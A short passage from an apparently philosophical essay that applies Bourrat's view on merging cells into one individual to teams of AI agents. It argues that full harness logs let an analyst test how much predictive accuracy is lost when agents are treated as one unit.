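Bourrat's position seems the most reasonable of the three, but it gives less support to merging agents than to merging cells. Biologists often can't measure every cell without disturbing the organism, whereas a harness can record every message and tool call. Computing limits may still justify treating a large team of agents as one unit when predicting far ahead. For two agents with complete logs, the analyst can usually make the prediction with the agents separate and again with them merged, and check how much accuracy merging loses.
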